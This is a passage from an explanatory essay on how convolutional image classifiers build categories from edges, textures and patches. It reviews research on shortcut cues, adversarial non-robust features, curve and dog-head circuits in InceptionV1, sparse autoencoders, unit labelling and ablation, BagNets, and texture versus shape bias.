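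When the Gabor filters had wavelengths of 4 or 5 pixels or more, the network did about equally well whether the black and white pixels or the single pixel were the same as in training, swapped or absent. The added random values still affected it, but accuracy stayed well above chance. The pixels probably had little effect because a Gabor filter adds up its input over many neighbouring pixels, so one odd pixel changes the output much less than an edge running the length of the filter.

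This protection reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from around 95 per cent to around 70. Some of the loss may come from discarding colour and from using only one wavelength at a time. Malhotra and colleagues also attribute part of it to the loss of fine, unstructured detail that ordinary networks use and people ignore. They caution that the filters do not give the network a preference for shape, since it would still learn any predictive cue coarse enough to pass through them.

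The experiment shows why it matters whether an observer reports that a first layer contains edge detectors or that it contains only edge detectors. A network that also has other filters in that layer, as AlexNet does, may still use a single pixel. That shortcut is much harder to use when every filter is a fairly coarse edge detector, so an observer who knew this about the layer would have good reason to think the shortcut less likely.

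### People and networks on the same task

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, gave people and networks the same new categories to learn. Each image showed a figure made of small coloured patches, grouped into five horizontal or vertical segments. Each of the five classes had its own shape, defined by the arrangement of the segments. Each class also had a second cue, which differed between experiments: the colour of a patch at a particular place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

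In each experiment, 25 people learned the classes over 300 trials, with feedback after each answer. The researchers then showed them new images. Some had only one of the cues, and others combined a shape from one class with a second cue from another. The researchers ran the same tests on a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet.

People relied on shape and mostly failed to learn the other cues. When the second cue was a patch, a segment or the patch size, and shape was absent from the test image, they scored between 20 and 24 per cent, where chance was 20. Even when shape appeared in only 80 per cent of training images and the second cue appeared in all of them, people scored only 18 to 24 per cent on the second cue. The colour of the whole figure was an exception. When both cues were equally reliable, 12 people used shape and 13 used colour, and when colour was more reliable, only 7 used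 shape.

The network did the reverse. When both cues were equally reliable, it learned something about shape but relied more on the other cue. When the other cue was more reliable, it used that cue almost exclusively.

People performed at chance with the patch and the segment even after the researchers removed shape from the task, told them which cue to look for, and gave them three seconds per image instead of one. Poor eyesight does not explain this, because in a pilot study people could point to a single patch with a typical error of a quarter of its width. The researchers suggest that keeping track of so many colours and places exceeds human working memory, a limit that networks do not share.

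People had also spent their lives in a world where shape is a good guide to what things are. To give a network a comparable history, *Feature blindness* used a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet designed to encourage reliance on shape. The researchers then froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last one on the new categories. This network used shape more, but it still relied on the other cue when that cue was more reliable.

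The researchers held the early filters fixed in this experiment, so the filters certainly survived the training. The same 49 layers supported one final layer that relied on the colour of a segment and another that relied on the size of the patches. Because both classifiers share these layers, nothing in them can help an observer tell the two classifiers apart. Although their training had favoured shape, the frozen layers must also have carried information about colour and patch size, and the final layer could use whichever of the three was most useful.

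### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In both studies, the researchers planted the cues themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for comparable cues in standard datasets. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with faint changes like those that make a network label a panda a "gibbon".

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to have an average of zero, the feature is useful if

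E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is called "non-robust". It predicts the label in ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse that prediction. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

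In the main experiment, the researchers chose a new target class for each training image. They then made tiny changes to the pixels that raised a trained network's score for that class, until the network assigned the image to it. They relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to any person might now have the label "frog". Finally, they trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

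The table gives the percentage of ordinary test images that the new network classified correctly. "Random" means the researchers chose each target class at random. "Fixed" means every image of one class received the same new label, so all dogs might be labeled as frogs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
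| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

With fixed labels, a network that learned from what people can see in those images would label every ordinary dog a frog and score close to zero. To label ordinary frogs correctly, the network had to learn from the faint changes, and those changes had to resemble something in real pictures of frogs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that standard datasets contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, and that networks use them.

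*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss such patterns because human vision is not sharp enough, or because people cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image. The patterns would then be real properties of the pictures, but not part of any human concept of a frog.

### Objections and later tests

The random-label result is weaker than it looks, because the small changes could also have slightly strengthened visible features of the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier on the altered images using only provably robust features. After training on the random-label set, it scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so visible features account for some of that result. After training on the fixed-label set, it scored 6.8 per cent, below chance,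 and Goh found no sign of the problem there.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples contain useful patterns. He constructed changes that fooled one network but left the answers of ten similar networks correct. These changes fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for changes made by the usual method. When he repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, the new network classified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary images correctly and gave 75.9 per cent the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible objects. Even with the usual method, his network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one (40.4 against 23.7 per cent). A different way of limiting the changes reversed that order, which suggests that the balance between visible and invisible patterns depends on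 the details of the attack. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful patterns explain every adversarial example.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both findings. Their networks reached 62.0 per cent with random labels and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones, but only 11.3 and 7.8 per cent with Nakkiran's kind of changes. The researchers also measured how much each adversarial example changed the answers of four other networks trained in the same way. When each pixel could change by at most 3 steps on a 255-step scale, about 40 per cent of successful attacks barely affected the other networks, so these attacks exploited quirks of the attacked network. With a limit of 8 steps, the figure was 0.2 per cent. Stronger attacks therefore seem to work mainly through patterns that separately trained networks share.

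Another objection is that the fragile patterns may not be features at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust patterns and another with only fragile ones. They trained networks on each version using one method that needs labels and three that don't, then used linear probes to test what the networks had learned. As a fraction of the score for ordinary images, the worst result across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust patterns and 0.307 for the fragile ones. Fragile patterns worked well only when the network learned from labels, and the researchers conclude that they are shortcuts tied to that kind of training. This counts against calling them general facts about images, but it strengthens the case that ordinary classifiers use shortcuts.

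Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects into a large error. On this account, a new network can learn from the altered images because the changes contain mixtures of many useful features. In small artificial networks, increasing superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real network, ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect. They found the same result using an indirect measure, but they do not rule out other causes.

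Li and Li (2024) provide theoretical support for the original account in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They assume that each class has sparse robust patterns and dense fragile patterns, and prove that ordinary training of a small convolutional network mainly learns the fragile ones. The proof shows how this could happen, but it doesn't establish whether photographs have that structure.

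### From constructed datasets to ordinary ones

In the main experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, the planted cues were present in every training image and almost perfectly predictive. Few accidental cues in an ordinary dataset would be that reliable, so the researchers also tried a pixel that appeared in only some of the images. When 90 per cent of the training images contained the pixel, VGG-16 scored around 70 per cent on clean test images, compared with around 90 per cent after ordinary training. When 70 per cent contained it, accuracy was higher but still below that of ordinary training. An imperfect cue can therefore still reduce accuracy, though the effect shrinks as the cue becomes less reliable.

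They say only that similar biases "may well be present" in ordinary datasets, and cite texture bias, the tendency to classify by surface pattern when it conflicts with shape, as a likely case. In terms of Bayes' rule, the planted cues help estimate P(E | S), the chance that a network relying on shortcuts has normal early layers, but not P(S), the share of ordinary networks that rely on shortcuts.

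The work on adversarial examples comes closer to an answer, because the original images were ordinary. It also suggests that H and S may not be mutually exclusive, since one network can use both visible shapes and invisible patterns. The experiment with fixed labels shows that the invisible patterns alone can be enough for fair accuracy. It does not measure how much an ordinary network depends on them when visible patterns indicate the same category.

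Crawford and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of that dependence. An ordinary network classified 94.1 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 3.7 per cent after changes of at most 3 steps per pixel. A network they trained to resist such changes scored 87.8 and 83.2 per cent. Patterns that survive small changes are therefore enough for most of the accuracy on this dataset, and the fragile ones may add only a few points. Yet in the ordinary network, changes too small for people to notice could override everything else in the picture. Patterns that survive small changes are also not necessarily the ones people use, since a snowy background would survive them too.

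## How are edges combined into detectors for curves, heads and cars?

The argument that early features show what categories a network has learned rests on how the network builds those categories from the features. It is strongest when someone traces the weights from layer to layer. A made-up unit, far smaller than any real one, illustrates the principle.

### Seventy-two inputs

In a simplified example, each position in a 3-by-3 grid has eight edge detectors, one for every 22.5 degrees of orientation from 0° (horizontal) to 157.5°. A detector outputs 1 if an edge of its orientation crosses its position and 0 otherwise. (Real edge detectors also respond weakly to neighbouring orientations.) A unit in the next layer receives all 72 outputs, multiplies each by a weight of −1, 0 or 1, and adds the results.

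The upper left quarter of a circle, drawn across the grid, is vertical at the bottom left, 67.5° at the middle left, 45° in the centre, 22.5° at the top middle and horizontal at the top right. A unit can detect this arc with a weight of 1 for each of those five edges, −1 for the edge at right angles to each, and 0 for everything else.

The arc then scores 5. The five positive weights are all for different orientations, and a straight line has only one, so no line can score more than 1. The lower right quarter of a circle runs between the same two corners of the grid but bulges the other way. It fits in the centre and conflicts at both ends, so it scores −1.

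The same inputs can also detect a corner, where a vertical edge along the left side meets a horizontal edge along the top. Only five of the 72 weights have to change. The three weights for the sloping parts of the arc become 0, and the weights for a vertical edge at the middle left and a horizontal edge at the top middle become 1.

| Pattern | Score from the arc unit | Score from the corner unit |
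|---|---|---|
| Arc | 5 | 2 |
| Arc bulging the other way | −1 | −2 |
| Corner | 2 | 4 |
| Any straight line | at most 1 | at most 2 |

If each unit also subtracts 3 from its total and sets negative results to zero, the arc unit responds only to the arc and the corner unit only to the corner.

With three choices for each of 72 weights, there are 3^72, or about 2 × 10^34, possible units. Most of them would be useless or nearly the same as others, but with so many possibilities, a few simple inputs can support a great many shapes. Identifying one of these units takes 72 × log₂ 3, or about 114, bits of information. Because all the possible units have the same edge detectors as inputs, knowing that those detectors are there provides none of this information and doesn't show what the network has built from them.

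### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The fifth layer of InceptionV1 contains ten units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to a different direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that these units take their input mainly from lines and smaller curves in the fourth layer. The weights that connect a small curve detector to a large one form a 5-by-5 grid. When both detectors are tuned to the same direction, the strong positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. A short curve that runs along the arc at any point therefore helps activate the large detector.

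Small curves that face the opposite way have negative weights along the same arc, like the weights of −1 in the invented example. If a small curve's direction differs slightly from the large detector's preferred direction, its weights are stronger on the side of the arc that it fits better. Across large curve detectors, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred direction.

The small curves form in a similar way. Gabor filters in the early layers combine into short lines, which combine into longer lines and small curves. At each step, the positive weights follow the tangent of the larger shape. The detectors become more selective in later layers. Curve units in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, but those in the fifth layer don't respond to it.

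This description simplifies the network in two ways. InceptionV1 compresses the fourth layer's maps into a smaller set before it applies the 5-by-5 filters. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights for these two steps together, which ignores the operation between them that sets negative numbers to zero. Each curve detector also has many small weights whose purpose they do not know.

### How the curve detectors were tested

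The researchers tested what makes these units respond. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a unit's output, and curves always appeared, even when they pushed the procedure towards varied images. They also drew artificial curves, the best of which raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, whatever the curve's colour. Sharp angles had less effect, and rounding them off increased the response. When the researchers rotated a photograph that strongly activated one unit, that unit's activation fell and the next unit in the family became more active.

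The results were less clear-cut for ordinary photographs. One researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated a particular curve unit. He grouped them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred direction. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation, and the strongest activations reliably came from curves.

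But the unit was active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the patches labelled as curves seemed to activate it weakly or not at all. Curves and imperfect curves produced about 55 per cent of its total activation. The researchers attribute much of the remainder to faint curves that the labeller had missed, which they found by checking which parts of each patch had activated the unit. That is plausible, but this check is less independent than the original labels. The unit was also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

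Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) carried out the most demanding test in *Curve Circuits* by building the detectors from scratch. They wrote a program that set the weights of a five-layer network, about 50,000 in all, from their understanding of the algorithm, without copying InceptionV1. The artificial units responded to drawn curves of various radii and directions much as InceptionV1's units did, but they did not reproduce those units' tolerance of different colours and textures. The hand-written weights therefore captured how InceptionV1 detects the shape of a curve, but not everything that makes its detectors work on photographs.

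A person can write 50,000 weights because most of them are rotated copies of others. Once someone knows how to detect a curve in one direction, the other directions need little further explanation.

### Combining textures

Textures combine in the same way edges do. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces the weights of the fifteen fourth-layer units that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. All fifteen get their input mainly from the same two groups of third-layer units, one for fine patterns and one for coarse. A detector's weights from the fine group are positive on one side and negative on the other, and its weights from the coarse group are the reverse. Rotating this arrangement produces a detector for another direction.

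Photographs often show an object in focus against a blurred background, so a change from fine to coarse detail is a useful sign of where the object ends. The next layer seems to use detectors of this change mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 fifth-layer units most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help to find boundaries. Some of the eight combine the change in detail with edges and changes in colour, and it often doesn't matter which side is more detailed.

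### Dog heads and cars

ImageNet's classes include about a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many units that respond to parts of dogs. Some of this specialization begins in the early layers. The fur detectors in the fifth layer combine simpler fur textures from the fourth, arranged so that the strands converge as they do at a parting.

Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. In three of them, the network has separate units for heads facing left and right, and negative weights between the two pathways sharpen the difference. Position matters, as it does for curves. For example, a unit that detects a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. A later unit has positive weights from both pathways, so it responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

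A much cruder detector would respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. InceptionV1 has some direct connections from such parts to the later head detectors, so the two pathways are only part of the mechanism. But they do affect classification, since removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

A unit in the eighth layer detects cars using the same arithmetic as the invented arc unit, with wheels and windows in place of edge orientations. It has positive weights for wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and for car windows in the upper part.

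The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, and has no unit devoted to cars. This is an example of superposition, the overlapping of features that Gorton and Lewis used to explain adversarial examples. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually separate the two signals again. A unit in the tenth layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, which have no obvious visual property in common.

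Superposition makes circuits much harder to trace. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Curve units come closer to having one meaning each, so the account of how edges become curves is more reliable than the account of how parts become animals and vehicles.

### Features spread over several units

Since 2024, researchers have returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that look for features spread over several units. Suppose x is the list of all activations in a layer at one position in the image. A sparse autoencoder learns to approximate it as

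x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activation across the units, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern. Training favours descriptions in which only a few strengths are above zero. This is the idea that Olshausen and Field applied to patches of photographs, with a layer's activations in place of the pixels.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on each of the first five layers. None of the ten original curve units preferred certain directions, and the autoencoders found further curve features that filled several of these gaps. They also separated some units with mixed meanings into distinct features. One second-layer unit that earlier researchers could not classify contributes to features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complicated edges.

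Another unit had seemed to detect curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split it into one feature for each direction and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The feature that responded to both directions weakened and the other two strengthened, as expected if the method was at fault.

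Gorton presents these results as examples and does not measure how common they are. InceptionV1 divides its units into parallel branches, and in the fourth and fifth layers the autoencoders covered only one branch. Later tests on the whole fifth layer showed that many features are spread over several branches, so the original analysis would have missed part of them.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the approach to the sixth to tenth layers, using autoencoders that allow exactly 32 active features at a time. To connect features in neighbouring layers, Bozoukov removed an activation closely related to one feature and looked for the largest change in the next layer. In one circuit, features for animals facing left and animals facing right both lead to a feature for animal faces, which leads to features for fluffy white dog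 fur and dogs' legs.

The first step resembles the dog-head circuit of Olah and colleagues, but the evidence is weak. Bozoukov shows a few chosen examples and describes the middle feature in one place as animal faces and in another as animals near the bottom of the picture. Both descriptions may fit the same example images, the problem Räz raised about upper layers in general.

More recent work suggests that the individual curve detectors may not be separate features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a method that groups patterns of activation into blocks. A block can be active or inactive, like an ordinary feature, but it also records where an input lies within a continuous range. A single block covered curves in every direction. On this account, the ten units reported in 2020 and Gorton's additional features are samples from one continuous representation, and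 the number of curve detectors depends partly on the tool used to find them.

The researchers also measured how the block represents direction. As a curve turns through an angle θ, the block's activity follows a closed path, which they separated into components:

m(θ) = Σ over ω of [a_ω cos(ωθ) + b_ω sin(ωθ)]

where ω is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed patterns of activation. The average activity is left out. The first component repeats only after a full turn, so it distinguishes all directions. It accounts for 59 per cent of the variation. The second repeats every 180 degrees and accounts for 18 per cent, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12. Fel and colleagues suggest that curve units that respond to two opposite directions draw on the second component.

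Their method assumes that a layer's activity is a sum of a few low-dimensional pieces. It recovered such pieces almost perfectly from artificial data they had built that way, but it is still a hypothesis that InceptionV1 works like this throughout. This is consistent with the finding that the network assembles curves from edges, but it suggests that a catalogue of single units describes the result only roughly.

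### Is the curve detector too easy a case?

Critics of this research accept the curve result but object that it proves little, because the task was too simple. Anyone can guess that a curve consists of short edges at gradually changing angles, so the researchers knew what to look for. People use deep networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, where there may be no good guess to start from. The work on the ten curve units also took months, though the researchers had expected it to take a week. And a large network has so many units and weights that someone who picks out sensible-looking connections can probably find a few convincing circuits by chance.

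Detecting curves in photographs is harder than this suggests, and conventional computer vision has arguably never solved it. High-low frequency detectors are a better answer to the objection, because nobody had predicted them and researchers explained them with the same methods. But they are also an early feature, only four layers from the pixels. The objection is strongest against the dog-head and car circuits, which have been through fewer tests and were not part of the hand-written network, which went only as far as curves.

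An algorithm can reduce the risk of choosing circuits by eye. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, describes one that deletes connections and tests how well the remainder does the original job of a category's output unit. It reports that a median of 5.0 per cent of the connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score. The circuits for different categories shared from under 1 to over 99 per cent of their connections.

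The circuits performed best with a median of 13.3 per cent of the connections left, reaching 188 per cent of the full network's score. According to the abstract, this is because pathways for competing categories inhibit one another in the full network. But a circuit that outperforms the full network may not accurately show how that network works, because deleting connections can create an ability as well as reveal one. Other researchers have made networks perform a task just by removing the weights that did not help.

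### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a way to label units without relying on a researcher's impression. They collected images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, then compared these places with the regions marked for each concept. The score is

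IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

with each area added up over the whole set of images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. In AlexNet, colours and textures were the most common concepts in the first two layers, and objects and parts became more common in the fifth.

Freiesleben finds the details unimpressive. He argues that the threshold of 0.04 is very low and unexplained, and that even the best examples reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most labelled units, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, and as many as 37 units match "airplane".

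Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This justifies using the score to compare networks, but not calling every unit above 0.04 a detector.

The unit's region covers only 0.5 per cent of the image area. If a concept covers 5 per cent and the whole region falls on it, the score is still only 0.005/0.05, or 0.10. Low scores are therefore partly a result of the method. In this example, a score of 0.04 would mean that about 42 per cent of the unit's region fell on the concept, compared with 5 per cent by chance. This is a real association, but more than half of the unit's strongest activations would still be outside the concept.

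Some of the labels are clearly wrong. For example, a unit in InceptionV1's fifth layer that best matches "cat" by this kind of measure appears to detect whiskers that point left.

One experiment suggests that single units still match human labels much better than random combinations of units do. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, which later layers could undo exactly, so the network lost no information. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent.

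The overlap score also reveals little about how useful a unit is for telling one image from another. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?* measures how often a unit is active when the object is present and how often it gives a false alarm. Both rates affect the accuracy in an example from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. One unit in a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes had an overlap of only 0.09 with aeroplanes, but when used alone to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other 998, it reached 85.6 per cent accuracy, with the two groups weighted equally.

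If the unit's two error rates were equal, it would be about six times as likely to respond to an aeroplane as to another object, which is useful evidence for later layers to combine. But in a set with two aeroplanes among 1,000 images, the same unit would produce fewer than two correct detections and about 144 false alarms. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) rightly treats false alarms as a separate test, because a unit can carry information about aeroplanes and still be a poor detector of them.

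### Removing the units

A match between a unit and a concept does not show that the network uses the unit. Under Freiesleben's test, a unit represents a concept only if removing the unit changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He doubts that the labelled units pass. His evidence comes from *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, in which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 one at a time. He puts the average loss for a class at about 8 per cent, with 50 per cent in an extreme case, and infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units from ResNet would probably do little harm.

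Removing a single unit reduced overall accuracy only slightly, but it caused large losses in particular classes. When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

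Removing several units at once had much larger effects than removing one, contrary to what Freiesleben expected. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference.

In a 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, a VGG-16 network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. The four most important of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5. When the researchers kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7 per cent. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy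 to 53.0 per cent on average.

These experiments answer part of Freiesleben's criticism, since small groups of units clearly matter to particular classes. They do not fully meet his test, because the researchers chose units by their effect on a class rather than their match to a concept. To show that a unit represents snow, they would need to remove it and find that this disrupts whatever depends on snow and nothing else.

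Even a unit that passed this test could serve as a shortcut, as a snow detector would in the classifier of huskies and wolves.

### Abstraction by repeated transformation

The idea that networks build general categories out of simple patterns also has a philosophical version. Empiricist philosophers hold that all ideas come from experience, but people experience only particular things. Every triangle anyone has seen had particular angles and sides, so it is hard to explain where the general idea of a triangle comes from. Cameron Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, looks for an answer in convolutional networks. He argues that abstraction can arise when a system repeatedly transforms its sensory input. In Freiesleben's summary, Buckner also argues that these networks can help explain how brains learn abstractions from examples.

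InceptionV1's second-layer edge units and its later dog-head units are simple examples of such a transformation. The edge units respond whichever side of an edge is darker, and the dog-head units respond whichever way the head faces, while earlier units respond differently to these cases.

The regress objection is that this explanation relies on the kind of general category it is meant to explain. If a network forms a general category of dogs by combining ears, snouts and fur, then "ear" is already a general category, since it covers both floppy and pointed ears. Explaining ears by curves, and curves by edges, only raises the same problem at a lower level. Either the explanation never ends, or it ends with a general idea whose origin is unexplained.

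In a network, however, the chain ends at the pixels. A first-layer filter responds to one arrangement of light and dark and doesn't depend on a general concept of an edge. This fits Le and Kayal's finding that only a combination of filters can detect edges in general. The network therefore forms its first general category, edges, by adding up particular patterns, and it can form the next one the same way.

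The reply explains how a network can form general categories without starting with any, but not why it forms the ones people use. By adding up alternatives, InceptionV1 forms a unit for dog heads facing either way, but also a single unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Buckner's argument does not depend on whether units match human categories because, as Freiesleben points out, Buckner does not claim that the abstractions are human concepts or that single units store them.

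## Can a network recognise a category from textures and small patches alone?

InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to a dog's head only when the head is on the correct side of the neck, but the network may not need such units to label a photograph "dog". Fur, an eye and a nose might be enough in any arrangement. In that case, much of the network's "dog" category would consist of small patterns. Researchers have tested this by building classifiers that ignore arrangement, and by showing ordinary networks pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another.

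### Adding up small patches

Before deep learning, the most successful image classifiers counted local patterns and ignored their positions, much as a program might guess the subject of a document by counting its words. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a deep network on the same principle and called it BagNet. They took ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which kept every receptive field within a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network converts each patch p into a list of 2,048 numbers, h(p), and the score for class c is

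score(c) = average over all p of [w(c) · h(p)]

where w(c) is a list of weights for that class, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The contribution of one patch never depends on what the rest of the picture shows. By this arithmetic, five unconnected wheels are stronger evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

The researchers measured top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct class is among the five with the highest scores. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, guessing would score 0.5 per cent. BagNet scored 87.6 per cent with 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2 per cent of the picture. With 17-pixel patches it scored 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet.

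Some of the most influential patches showed parts of the object, such as flamingos' beaks, but others did not. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs tend to hold the fish up. It identified book jackets mainly by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites.

Ordinary networks share some of this behaviour. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures with an algorithm that roughly preserves their local patterns. People found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. The researchers also replaced patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches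 more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which seem to combine information over larger distances.

BagNets show that a classifier can do well without using the arrangement of distant parts of an image. They leave open whether edges and textures alone are enough, because a small patch can contain a complex pattern, such as a whole beak in a 33-pixel patch. Even the 9-pixel patches, which are narrower than the filters in AlexNet's first layer, pass through dozens of layers before the network adds up the evidence.

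### Texture against shape

A network that could succeed with local patterns might still use overall shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with cue-conflict images, in which texture and shape indicate different classes. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these from 160 object pictures and 48 texture pictures, covering 16 everyday categories. The textures included repeated objects, such as many bottles side by side.

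People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category, with no instruction to prefer shape or texture. The researchers gave the same images to four networks trained on ImageNet and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which leaves out answers that matched neither cue. People's shape bias was 95.9 per cent. AlexNet's was 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet's 31.2, ResNet-50's 22.1 and VGG-16's 17.2. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so a network with detectors for curves and dog heads still chose the texture more than twice as often as the shape.

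The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the class. They called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81 per cent, and it could still classify ordinary ImageNet pictures with 82.6 per cent top-5 accuracy. BagNets did much worse on the repainted pictures, as this table of top-5 accuracies shows. (The first column differs slightly from Brendel and Bethge's figures.)

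| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs because the photographs contain informative local patterns. A network of the same design learned to use larger structures when it was trained on images with those patterns removed.

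### Edges without an overall shape

"Shape" can mean the outline of a whole object or a local feature such as the bend in a hammer's claw. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate the two. They started with black silhouettes of six objects that VGG-19 could classify, including a camel, a violin and a hammer. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. In another they kept the overall shape but made the outline saw-toothed.

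VGG-19 still ranked the correct label among its top five for five of the six rearranged silhouettes, but for none of the jagged ones, where the correct label ranked 96th on average. People given one second to look named 92 per cent of the jagged objects but only 23 per cent of the rearranged ones.

The experiment used only six objects, but the contrast is large and suggests that VGG-19 recognised silhouettes by short stretches of contour. Several of its wrong answers for the jagged pictures were curly-haired dogs, which have similar local edges.

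Another experiment in the study gives little support to the idea that texture dominates. Baker and colleagues filled each of 40 object silhouettes with another object's texture. VGG-19's top prediction matched the shape for five of them, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31.

### How training changes the preference

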